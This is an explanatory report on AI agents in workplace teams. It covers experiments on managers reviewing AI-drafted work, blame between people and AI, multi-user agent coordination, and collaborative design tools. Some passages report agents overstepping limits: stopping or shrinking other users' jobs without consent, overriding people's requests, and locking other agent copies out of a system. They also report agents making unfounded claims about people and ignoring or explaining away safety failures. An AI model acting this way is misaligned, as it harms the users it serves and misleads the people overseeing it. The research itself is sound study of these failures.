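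In this subgroup, the review score fell by 7 points (about 16%), and requests for another reviewer rose by 22 points (about 44%). The managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes an interview with a manager at a company that has an agent called Kevin. The manager described how people there talk about errors: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

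Delegation alone doesn't seem to explain this. Managers who thought Alex, the human, had drafted the documents scored slightly higher than the tool group and asked for another reviewer less often.

The errors managers missed matter more than the label. Even in the full sample, managers in the tool group found only 41% of the errors in documents they knew they were supposed to check. They had twenty minutes for five documents, which is tight, but many managers approve documents faster than that.

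### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the four-person team that ran the experiment. Three of the four work for BCG's own research institute. The summary gives the fall as 18% and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarises coverage in The Wall Street Journal, does the same. A reader would reasonably conclude that the label made managers in general less careful, which the experiment did not find.

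BCG's summaries don't explain the 18%, which probably comes from a different version or measure of the same fall of about 7 points. In the March 2026 draft, which is marked preliminary, the review score drops by 16%, but the share of errors found drops from 37% to 30%, a relative drop of 19%. Heil (2026), in a newsletter also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describes a later version in which the fall is 17% and the other main figures haven't changed. The overall effect on errors found is still not significant.

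### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Subgroup results are weaker evidence than results for a whole sample, for several reasons that all apply here.

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each version of the story. The label's effect on the review score was 8.4 points worse in the subgroup than among other managers, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. The evidence for a difference in requests for another reviewer is much stronger. The differences in accountability are not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

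Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways. If a label has no effect and they test ten unrelated splits, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the characteristics that the researchers balanced across the three versions: the managers' field, how often they review work and how often they use AI. Whether the organisation lists agents on a chart isn't among them, and the full analysis plan isn't public. According to Heil, this split was not the main one the researchers had registered.

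Organisations that put agents on their organisation charts also tend to be larger, and more of the managers who responded on their behalf were junior (43%, against 30% elsewhere). Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily AI use could produce the same pattern, and none did. They do not report checking seniority, which could matter because junior managers may have more reason to want somebody else's signature on a document.

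The result is more plausible because Wiles and colleagues had a sensible reason to expect it. People who have never seen an AI employee may not take the phrase seriously, while those who see one on an organisation chart every day might. The finding is therefore worth testing again with several hundred managers from organisations that list AI employees on their charts, but it is too uncertain for a company to treat 16% as the size of a job title's harmful effect.

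### When asking for a second reviewer is sensible

The later version calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect because managers seem to pass the work on before anyone can blame them for it. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly says that the managers feel that checking the work is already somebody else's job, not necessarily that the work is good.

The results can also be read more favorably. Most managers caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice under the ticket rules. Managers in the subgroup who reviewed ALEX-3's work checked less well than those in the tool group, but they were more willing to get help and made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often.

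Nobody observed what the second reviewers would have found, but a rough calculation suggests that the extra second reviews might have made up for the weaker first reviews. I am assuming that each second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, and that managers ask for a second review regardless of how well they did their own. In the tool group, the first reviewer finds 37% of the errors and half of the documents go to a second reviewer, so together they find about 49%. In the AI employee group, the first reviewer finds 30% and 72% of the documents go to a second reviewer, which also gives about 49%. Quality would be the same, but colleagues would do nearly 50% more second reviews. If those colleagues also checked less carefully because ALEX-3 had written the document, quality would fall as well.

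### Blaming the human more

A second set of experiments seems to point the other way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people across four studies to imagine either a person and an AI or two people working as a team to process bank loans. After an error came to light, participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. They read that the team was responsible but had no clue about which member had caused the error.

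| Error, and whose place the participant took | Share given to the person, AI partner | Share given to the person, human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, own team | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information, somebody else's team | 66 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers, somebody else's team | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay, own team | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination, somebody else's team | 64 | 55 |
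| Discrimination, own team (repeat) | 56 | 45 |

In every case, participants gave the person more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, even when they were judging themselves. In the first row, they blamed themselves more than they would have with a human colleague, but still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as having little freedom to act differently, so they look to the human as the one who could have stepped in. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Neither feeling threatened by AI nor beliefs about whether an AI has a mind explained it. The researchers didn't register their studies in advance, and people who imagine a bank audit aren't risking their jobs by accepting blame. But the effect appeared in all four studies,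 so it's harder to dismiss as chance than an effect found in a single subgroup.

### Whether both findings can hold

For most managers, the two studies' findings don't conflict. Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI tool with an AI employee, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. In the full sample, managers took about 58 points of accountability for documents from ALEX-3, the AI, and about 56 for those from Alex, the human. Nyilasy and colleagues would expect a difference in that direction, but this one is too small to mean much.

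The two studies do disagree in the subgroup. Those managers took about 42 points of responsibility for ALEX-3's documents and about 57 for Alex's, so they took less when the employee was an AI. If both results are real, something about these managers or their workplaces must reverse the effect.

Perceived autonomy is a plausible explanation. If people excuse an AI because it seems to have no freedom, then a company that gives it a name, a job description and a place on the org chart weakens that excuse, and some of the blame should shift to the AI. Researchers could test this by repeating Nyilasy and colleagues' scenario with an AI that has a job title, but neither team has done so.

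Timing may also matter. The managers were approving documents before anything had gone wrong, whereas the loan teams had already caused harm. A manager who skims ALEX-3's budget in March could easily feel that ALEX-3 is responsible, then find in June that everyone else thinks the manager should have read it properly.

### The moral crumple zone

That manager may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the nurses and the sepsis alarm, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who acts as a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organisation that built it.

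One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Many people blamed the operators, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. Team Agent's emoji similarly appeared on a request that nobody was handling.

The loan experiments fit Elish's idea fairly well, since observers gave the person about two thirds of the responsibility without any evidence of what that person had done. They don't prove it, because the imagined employee might have had plenty of control. An employee who could reject any loan and had time to read each one would deserve much of the blame, while one who had to approve 200 a day on the AI's recommendation would be in the crumple zone Elish describes.

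### A named owner, a second check or a different label

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with a human owner explicitly accountable for its work. This would be a change for many organisations. BSI, the British standards body, reports limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* that managers told researchers at the Wharton business school it is unclear who should be held responsible when AI fails.

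The ALEX-3 experiment didn't test named ownership, so the best evidence for it is indirect. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people doing a simulated flight task followed faulty automation less often when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. This suggests that an owner should answer for the accuracy of the agent's work as well as the amount. But the students in the simulator knew that somebody would soon examine their results, and a name in a company register may have much less effect after six months without anyone asking about it.

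A company that names an owner for an agent can also create a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent. To avoid this, the owner needs to see what the agent is doing, be able to pause it, and have time to check its work. Team Agent took instructions from as many as nine people in one team, so holding one of them responsible for its mistakes would have been unfair unless that person could also overrule the other eight.

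With a required second check, two reviewers who each find 37% of the errors independently would together find about 60%, but they may not be independent. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report. Both members of a crew tend to look where the machine directs them. A second check should therefore help most when the second person brings different knowledge or works from a different source, as the pharmacist does. Wiles and colleagues add that the second check should supplement careful checking by the first reviewer, who may otherwise leave the job to the second.

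They also suggest minimum standards of review for important decisions. Bainbridge's remark about logs applies here, because a reviewer can tick "I have checked the figures" as absently as an operator can copy down a temperature. It is probably better to ask reviewers for something they can't produce without looking, such as which invoice they compared with the total. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

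The easiest remedy is to keep calling the agent a tool rather than an employee. Only the subgroup result supports this, but it doesn't seem to have a downside. In the experiment, the employee label didn't make managers any more eager to adopt AI or learn to work with it.

Maya could own the agent that announces releases, with the right to pause it, while Luis reads each announcement before it goes out. Tom knows the software better than Luis, but he would mostly check the same facts as Maya. Luis knows which promises customers misread, and he will have to answer their questions if the button isn't there. Reading the announcement might take him ten minutes per release, which the team should count as part of his job. Somebody else also has to be able to pause the agent when Maya is on holiday.

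## What happens when each person brings their own agent?

Maya owns the agent that announces releases, but it works for the whole team, as Team Agent did. Companies have also begun to sell agents that each work for one person. If Maya, Tom, Priya and Luis each have one, the four agents will soon have to deal with each other over something the team shares, such as a testing budget, a codebase or a dinner order. Each agent has instructions from its own user, but perhaps nobody has told any of them what to do for the group.

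Suppose the four order dinner on a release night. Their agents can take over dividing up the money, sharing what each person wants, checking that everyone has chosen something and deciding who places the order. Other things that people do when they order together would probably disappear, such as Tom overhearing Luis say he isn't hungry, or Luis taking a cheaper dish because Priya covered for him last week. Nobody would think to put these in an instruction, and an agent that gets information only from its own user can't pick them up.

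### Four things to share

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this arrangement with simulated users, as part of a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs. The arrangement already exists in products. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, several people's agents can add to one group cart on the delivery service DoorDash, and OpenAI's "dots" give each person an agent in a space they share with teammates. The study has 77 scenarios in four environments:

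- **Computing budget:** the agents of 4 to 16 researchers share one night's budget for running AI jobs, which is too small for all of them.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers' agents each try to get a change into shared code before a release, without enough time to test every change.
- **Clinic:** 17 to 52 callers' agents deal with a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment and rebook that person.
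- **Group order:** the agents of 4 to 16 people arrange a shared meal or trip. One person makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish, and the order succeeds if it honours the request.

All but the three merge-queue scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, the researchers compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. The table shows the results for two Claude models as percentages.

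| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue: value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
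| Group order: requests honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Models from OpenAI and Alibaba mostly showed the same pattern, but with the computing budget, teams of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max did better than the single agent in 7 of 25 scenarios. In the clinic, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol booked 93% of urgent patients when each patient gave all the details in one call, but only 57% when the details came in over two to five calls. The single agent booked 97% and 93% in the same two conditions.

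The gap exists partly because a single agent reads everyone's messages. In the dinner scenarios it could also read everyone's health notes, and colleagues may not want to share that kind of information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* lists private information, different roles and conflicting aims among the difficulties for an agent that serves several people. Personal agents have a version of the privacy problem too. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) test how assistants schedule meetings with each other while deciding what to reveal about the people they represent.

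Messages between agents didn't always help. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81%) than when they could (70%). Without messages, they could still read the shared patient notes, which explains how they managed but not why messages made things worse.

### When nobody sets the priorities

In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but their jobs need 288 million. Nadia's jobs provide the evidence for Monday's decision on whether to launch a product. Omar's are routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa writes that "Friday is genuinely fine" for hers. Anyone who read all the messages would probably postpone Rosa's jobs and cut some of Omar's, but each agent starts with only its own user's message.

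The jobs all start automatically, and unless someone stops some of them early, they will compete for the budget and many will never finish. In larger teams, most agents never tried to change a job. Among agents running Sonnet 5, the share that tried during the night fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

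*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found a similar problem in teams of agents with a common task. These teams were less likely than a single agent to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones that came up. Jones attributes much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the bystander effect that one of Team Agent's users described. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

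Some agents interfered too much. Any agent could stop any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times a night. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two nights, and Opus 5 agents never did. But the group usually got more valuable work done on nights when this happened, so an agent like this could increase a team's total output while angering the person whose work it stopped.

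Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better at every size, even if the leader could only give advice. In teams of four and eight, a leader who ranked jobs strictly by value also beat the single agent. The comparison with the single agent isn't quite fair, because every leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

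The merge queue results suggest that knowing the priorities matters more than having a leader. In the hardest scenario, teams of Opus 5 merged 65% of the possible value without a leader and only 38% with a leader who had no guidance. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority and appointed no leader, the teams reached 97%. Sonnet 5 teams reached 95%, but they also needed an instruction to drop the last change on the list. These last two figures are rough because each comes from only five runs. An extra agent that doesn't know which change matters most can do little except send more messages. In a human team, Omar would probably know without asking that a launch decision comes before his routine checks.

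### How two agents get a dinner order wrong

In the dinner scenarios, the necessary message usually existed but often arrived too late. An agent works in turns. It may read the menu, change the cart and pay in a single turn, and it receives new messages only when that turn ends. The same thing happens in this invented order for Maya's team. The team has $90 to spend, the cart rejects any dish that would push the total over $90, and only Maya's agent can pay because it opened the cart.

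1. Luis's agent tells the others that Luis will have the lamb for $26. Maya's dish costs $24 and Tom's $25, which leaves $15 for Priya.
2. Luis remembers his late lunch and asks for the $9 soup instead, so that Priya can have the $28 salmon. His agent swaps the dishes in the cart and messages the other three. The four dishes would now cost $86.
3. Tom's agent is in the middle of a turn, so it hasn't received the new message. It finds soup where it expected lamb, treats this as a mistake and puts the lamb back.
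4. Priya's agent has read the message and tries to add the salmon. The cart refuses because the total would be $103, so the agent settles for a $15 salad.
5. Maya's agent, also in the middle of a turn, sees four meals for exactly $90, which fits the only message it has from Luis's agent. It pays. The message about the soup arrives at the start of its next turn.

Tom's and Maya's agents relied on a message that had gone out of date within minutes, as an agent might rely on the old noon checklist. If the four had been sitting at a table, Luis would have said "just soup for me" and the other three would have heard him.

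In at least 94% of the study's completed team orders, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request arrived before the agent paid in only 47% to 67% of orders, depending on the model. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it arrived before payment, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't. Late messages therefore explain a good deal of the problem, but agents still often failed to meet requests they had received in time.

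Paliskara and colleagues would call the return of the lamb an "override", a change that goes against the person's request and makes their order worse. Between 65% and 77% of team runs had at least one, and in one run Sonnet 5 agents made 519. In 45% of the Opus 5 runs with an override, though, the agents had restored the request by the time they paid.

Agents also made claims about people that had no basis in anything the agents had read. For example, Tom's agent might assure the others that Luis is always starving after a release. At least one such claim appeared in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. These percentages are uncertain because a Claude model made the judgements and nobody compared them with human ones. The researchers also couldn't establish that overrides or unsupported claims caused the failed orders. In a real team, the claims would be a problem even if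 they didn't cause failures, because Luis isn't in the agents' conversation and can't correct what a colleague's agent says about him.

Written house rules helped somewhat. The rules barred agents from changing another person's dishes without asking and from paying before everyone had something in the cart. The share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, but most runs still had an override. The researchers also changed the ordering software and reran orders that had failed. The table shows how many then succeeded.

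| Change to the software | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a designated lead agent can pay | 47% | 29% |
| An agent can't pay while it has unread messages | 73% | 62% |

The first row is fairly high because agents behave differently from run to run. Choosing who pays made almost no difference, because a lead agent that hasn't read about the soup will still pay for the lamb. The block on unread messages would have made Maya's agent read about the soup while it could still change the order.

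### Two coding agents and one program

Long before they had agents, programmers sharing code made conflicting changes that could go unnoticed for some time. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, describes one developer changing how part of a program works while another writes code that depends on the old version. The conflict may not appear until someone combines their work.

CooperBench (2026) tests whether pairs of coding agents can avoid such clashes. It has 652 tasks based on 12 real code libraries. In each task, two agents build separate features that each could complete alone, but the features may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. Tests written by experts then show whether both features work. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from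 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents this as a critical gap in what AI can do.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't make the pairs succeed more often. CooperBench attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about what the partner was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Most failures therefore came from a lack of what Klein and colleagues had asked for in their ten challenges, such as predictability and keeping to an agreement. A message channel alone doesn't provide these.

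Both models are now more than a year old, and newer agents can work together well when they have the same goal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared their findings in a common folder while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. Teams solved up to four times as many puzzles as the same number of agents working independently. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in organised phases solved 78%.

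The benefit is less clear for building software. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 working alone and in teams, each at two levels of effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant gain.

None of these newer experiments gave each agent a different person to serve, so they don't overturn the results of *Worse Together*. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress. Unlike solving a puzzle, choosing dinner for four people who want different things usually has no such measure.

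### What real colleagues might do

The simulated users had little chance to step in. In the dinner scenario with the most detail, they were in meetings until about seven and had told their agents not to wait for them. Paliskara and colleagues also designed every scenario so that people's requests would compete, so the results can't show how often agents clash in a real office. The Claude models ran with extended reasoning turned off in the merge queue and the group orders, which may have made them more careless. The lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT teams had it turned on and also honoured fewer requests than a single agent did.

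Real colleagues might notice a conflict and settle it themselves. Luis would probably see the lamb on the order confirmation and offer to swap with Priya when the food came. Nadia and Rosa might have agreed over lunch whose jobs could wait. A simulation can't show these repairs, but it also can't show damage to relationships, such as whether Priya would blame Tom for what his agent did to her salmon order.

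Agents may also ask people to step in. *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. They assumed someone was sabotaging their work, and some locked the others out of the system. But with a newer model, Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026). The agents cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked people to resolve the conflict.

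But people can't settle a conflict they don't notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for 69 employees. Some agents ran a weaker model and got worse prices, but the people they represented rated their deals just as fair. Trading is different from teamwork, but the same thing could happen when agents divide a team's resources. Luis would notice the wrong dinner within an hour, but it might take him months to notice that Tom's agent kept getting the best testing slots because it ran a better model.

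## Which design features keep people and agents aware of each other?

Luis would notice much sooner that Tom's agent kept getting the best testing slots if the team's calendar showed which agent had booked each slot, for whom and when. Designers of group software have worked on this sort of problem for decades. The London control room staff kept track of one another by sitting within earshot, but two people who edit the same file from different cities see and hear almost nothing of each other's work. An agent makes this harder because it has no face or voice to notice and often can't detect what its human colleagues are doing.

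### Questions to ask about any colleague

*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2002) lists what people keep track of when groups of two to five work at the same time in a shared space, such as an electronic whiteboard. In short, they track who is there, what each person is doing and where, and what has already changed. The list draws on earlier research and on observations of people solving puzzles, laying out newspapers and directing air traffic.

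They had only people in mind. When one of the colleagues is an agent, each question has two sides:

| Question | What a person needs to see of the agent | What the agent needs to register of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Which agent is active, and who asked it to work | Who made each change, and who is free to answer a question |
| What? | The step it is on, and the goal behind that step | Whether an edit is a correction, a contribution or separate work |
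| Where? | The file or paragraph it is working on, and what else it can change | Where the person is working, so that it can stay out of the way |
| What has changed? | What it has altered since the person last looked, and how | What the person altered while the agent was idle or busy with a step |

The "where" question includes reach, Gutwin and Greenberg's term for the area in which somebody can change things. People at a whiteboard can usually guess each other's reach. An agent's reach is everything it has permission to change, which may be far more than anyone has seen it change. For example, the person making the unfinished poster didn't know Team Agent could post a link to it until the agent did so.

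People can answer most questions about what a teammate is doing without asking anybody. When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and doesn't need to be told. In a study that Gutwin and Greenberg cite, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was using it. An agent makes no visible movements, and it can change twenty files at once. Colleagues can still see that the files have changed, much as an air traffic controller sees an aircraft's label switch from "approaching" to "landed", but by then it is too late to object.

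Designers therefore have to build a substitute for the arm. Gutwin and Greenberg preferred to show information where the action happens, because people already know how to read it there. But anyone looking at another part of the document will miss it. A separate overview window solves that problem but gives people one more thing to watch.

### Ten designers who stopped helping

Most work on agents has focused on the middle column of the table. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed what happens when the right-hand column is missing. They built an agent for Figma, a program where designers arrange web pages on a shared canvas. Designers spoke their instructions and clicked on the items they meant. The agent then worked in visible steps, while a small character on the canvas showed where it was and short messages reported its progress.

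Ten professional designers used it for two tasks that took about 40 minutes in total. All ten felt they were working with the agent, instead of handing over a job and reviewing it afterwards. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Before the agent finished, they could see when it had misunderstood them or when their instructions had been unclear. One designer saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and started collecting reference images for the next section.

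They also wanted to join in, but the agent kept no record of who had changed what. It checked its progress by comparing the canvas before and after each round of work, so if a designer moved a picture during a round, the agent could treat the new position as a mistake and move the picture back. Tom's agent put the lamb back in the dinner order for much the same reason.

Designers who ran into this stopped editing while the agent worked and saved their ideas about collaboration for the interview. Some had been wary from the start because other agents they had used lost track of the task when someone changed something partway through. These designers could see from the agent's visible steps exactly where they could help, which probably made it more frustrating that they couldn't.

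### How CLEO sorts a designer's edits

For a second study, Son and colleagues built CLEO, an agent that keeps the designer's actions separate from its own:

1. When a designer gives it a job, CLEO compares the canvas with its last record to find out what the designer changed while it was idle.
2. During the job, it logs the designer's actions and its own separately and writes a summary of each.
3. Before each new round of work, it compares the designer's actions with its plan. If they conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction, it updates the plan. Otherwise it treats them as the designer's own work and carries on.

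Suppose Priya asks CLEO to lay out a help page with four sections. While it works, she makes the first heading smaller, writes the fourth section herself, and copies the half-finished page to a corner of the canvas to try another colour. CLEO should use the smaller heading in the other sections, drop the fourth section from its plan, and leave the copy alone. Priya doesn't label any of these edits, so the language model inside CLEO has to infer how to respond to each one from what she touched and what it still has to do.

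Twelve professional designers worked with CLEO for about 70 minutes after a warm-up. They made 255 requests, or "turns", each lasting until the agent stopped working. In an interview in the next session, they went through recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of the 255 turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
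| Worked on the canvas at the same time | 33.73% |
| Gave it another instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. The 33.73% represents 86 turns in which a person and the agent worked at the same time. Designers showed CLEO a change by making it themselves, finished parts of the job it hadn't reached, or copied pieces of its unfinished work to use elsewhere.

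Designers stepped in for several reasons besides correcting mistakes. They acted because of the quality of CLEO's work in 15.29% of turns and because it had misread the task in 10.59%. In 14.51% they wanted something they could use sooner, in 9.80% they were ready to adjust fine details, and in 4.31% the unfinished page gave them a new idea. A more capable agent would leave fewer mistakes to correct, but designers would still get ideas from watching it.

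The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that CLEO's sorting of edits made designers willing to join in. The ten designers in the earlier study had different tasks, and their agent also lacked CLEO's stop button and voice interruption. Son and colleagues analysed what people did, not the quality of their pages or how often CLEO classified edits correctly. The figure for watching may also be higher than it would be in regular use, because designers who didn't yet know what CLEO could do tended to watch it from start to finish.

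Each designer also worked alone with CLEO, so any edit CLEO hadn't made had to be the designer's. On a canvas that Maya's whole team shares, the agent would have to tell Priya's edits from Tom's. It would also need a way to decide what to do when Priya makes the heading smaller and Tom makes it larger again.

### Agents that respond to a changing document

CLEO uses a person's edits to adjust its own work, while *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to start conversations. The system adds a group of AI agents to a document in Notion, a program for shared notes and plans. The user gives each agent a role, such as a manager who worries about the budget.

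When the user pauses for two seconds after typing, the system picks at least three relevant agents. Each agent rates, from 0 to 1, how much the changed passage needs new ideas, discussion or evaluation. If the average rating for any of these exceeds 0.75, the agents start discussing the passage. A small bubble then appears beside it, showing the topic and the agents taking part. The user can ignore the bubble, read the discussion, join in, remove an agent, or drag a useful remark into the document. If the agents need to know what the user wants, the bubble gets a red border.

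Twenty people each spent 30 minutes improving one event plan with DocuTeam and 30 minutes improving another with a simpler version. In the simpler version, the same kind of discussion took place in a side panel, and only when the user started it. Two experienced event planners rated the 40 finished plans without knowing which version each came from.

| Average | DocuTeam | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
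| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Relevance (out of 5) | 3.30 | 2.78 |
| Specificity (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.28 |
| Workability (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Messages the user sent to steer a discussion | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Words the user added or changed | 449 | 323 |

People using DocuTeam sent 46% fewer steering messages because the agents could see what the users were working on without being told. The gain in specificity is convincing, but the gains in novelty and relevance are barely statistically significant, and the difference in workability is not significant.

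The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unprompted discussions from the effect of placing them beside the text. In interviews, people credited both. One said it was hard to keep track of even five discussions in the side panel, while the bubbles made it obvious what each was about.

Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the versions. Lee and colleagues think this is because people spent less effort directing the agents but more effort taking in what they said. Some felt overwhelmed by information arriving from several places at once. People were also no more confident in their DocuTeam plans, perhaps because the agents kept raising objections, although the raters preferred those plans.

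Team Agent also responded to documents without being asked, and its comments about old versions wasted a morning of developers' time. DocuTeam had an easier job because its documents were short and current, and each had one human author present to deal with the bubbles. A shared folder with three years of drafts would be a much harder test. If several people were editing, the system would also have to determine whose change deserved a discussion and who should answer the agents' questions.

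### A plan that both sides can edit

Gutwin and Greenberg left the future off their list because colleagues can only predict what a person will do next. An agent that writes a plan before it acts is easier to predict, since software can display the plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) also let the user rewrite the plan in *Cocoa*, their system for scientific researchers. They presented the full study at a conference in April 2026.

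When a researcher calls on the agent Cocoa from inside a project document, it inserts a proposed list of steps. The researcher can change the steps, add others, and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The steps run one at a time, so if the agent's literature search misses an important paper, the researcher can add it before the next step uses the results. They can also change the rest of the plan after seeing the early results.

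An editable plan shows who has each step, what the step is for and how far the work has got. It also shows the agent which steps to leave to the person. The rounds of questions that Lindley and colleagues observed help people work out what they want, and an editable plan lets them check how the agent interpreted their answers.

In a laboratory study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat-based system and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. This second study was too small and short to show whether people would keep editing plans once the novelty wore off.

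Editing a plan also takes effort. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving people while an agent carried out a plan greatly improved the agent's performance but demanded a lot of mental effort from them. That effort is reasonable for a long literature review but not for fixing a typo.

One advantage of this kind of shared plan over the refund team's checklist is that the agent works directly from it. If Maya changes noon to three o'clock in the plan, the agent's next step changes too. But somebody still has to make the change, and nobody did on the day of the outage.

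### Marking what an agent wrote

Software has long been able to show who wrote what. The techniques that Gutwin and Greenberg collected include showing each author's text in a different colour and drawing a line from an object to somebody's name. Text from an agent needs two names, because readers may want to know both who asked for it and which agent produced it.

The best evidence comes from *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025), a study in which 30 people in 14 real teams used a document editor with AI agents for a week. Teams could work on their own writing project or a set essay. The agents made suggestions in comments and never changed the text directly. When somebody inserted a suggestion, it appeared in a different colour until a person approved it. Everyone on the team could see each agent's instructions, task list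 and log of completed tasks.

In the 13 teams with complete records, people accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to a comment. In 48 of these cases, someone other than the requester accepted the suggestion. These acceptances took about an hour on average, though a few very long gaps, including one of almost 23 hours, raised that figure. People took two minutes on average to accept suggestions they had requested themselves. This suggests that visible requests let one person ask an agent for something and a colleague decide about it later. With a private chatbot, the first person would have had to copy the answer into the document and explain it.

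The comments took up much more attention than the coloured text. Agents wrote 376 of the 468 comments, often because someone had given an agent a task covering the whole document. People accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that agents started, and ignored some of the others when there were too many. A suggestion about the sentence someone is working on is easier to use than one about a paragraph they finished yesterday.

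Although agents were visible to everyone, people mostly regarded an agent as belonging to whoever had created it, and creators made ten of the eleven changes to existing agents. About 23% of participants didn't feel in control of the text. Lehmann and colleagues had no teams without the colour markers on AI text, so nobody knows whether the markers made people check that text more carefully.

A colour that lasts only until approval shows that nobody has accepted the text yet, but it doesn't show who wrote it. If Tom approves a paragraph after a quick glance, Luis later sees ordinary black text and has no reason to suspect that nobody has read it closely. A more permanent record would help Luis and make the agent's changes easier to find if the team had to undo them. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) proposes a workspace in which an agent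 records who contributed each item and where it came from. The workspace is a design concept and has not been tested.

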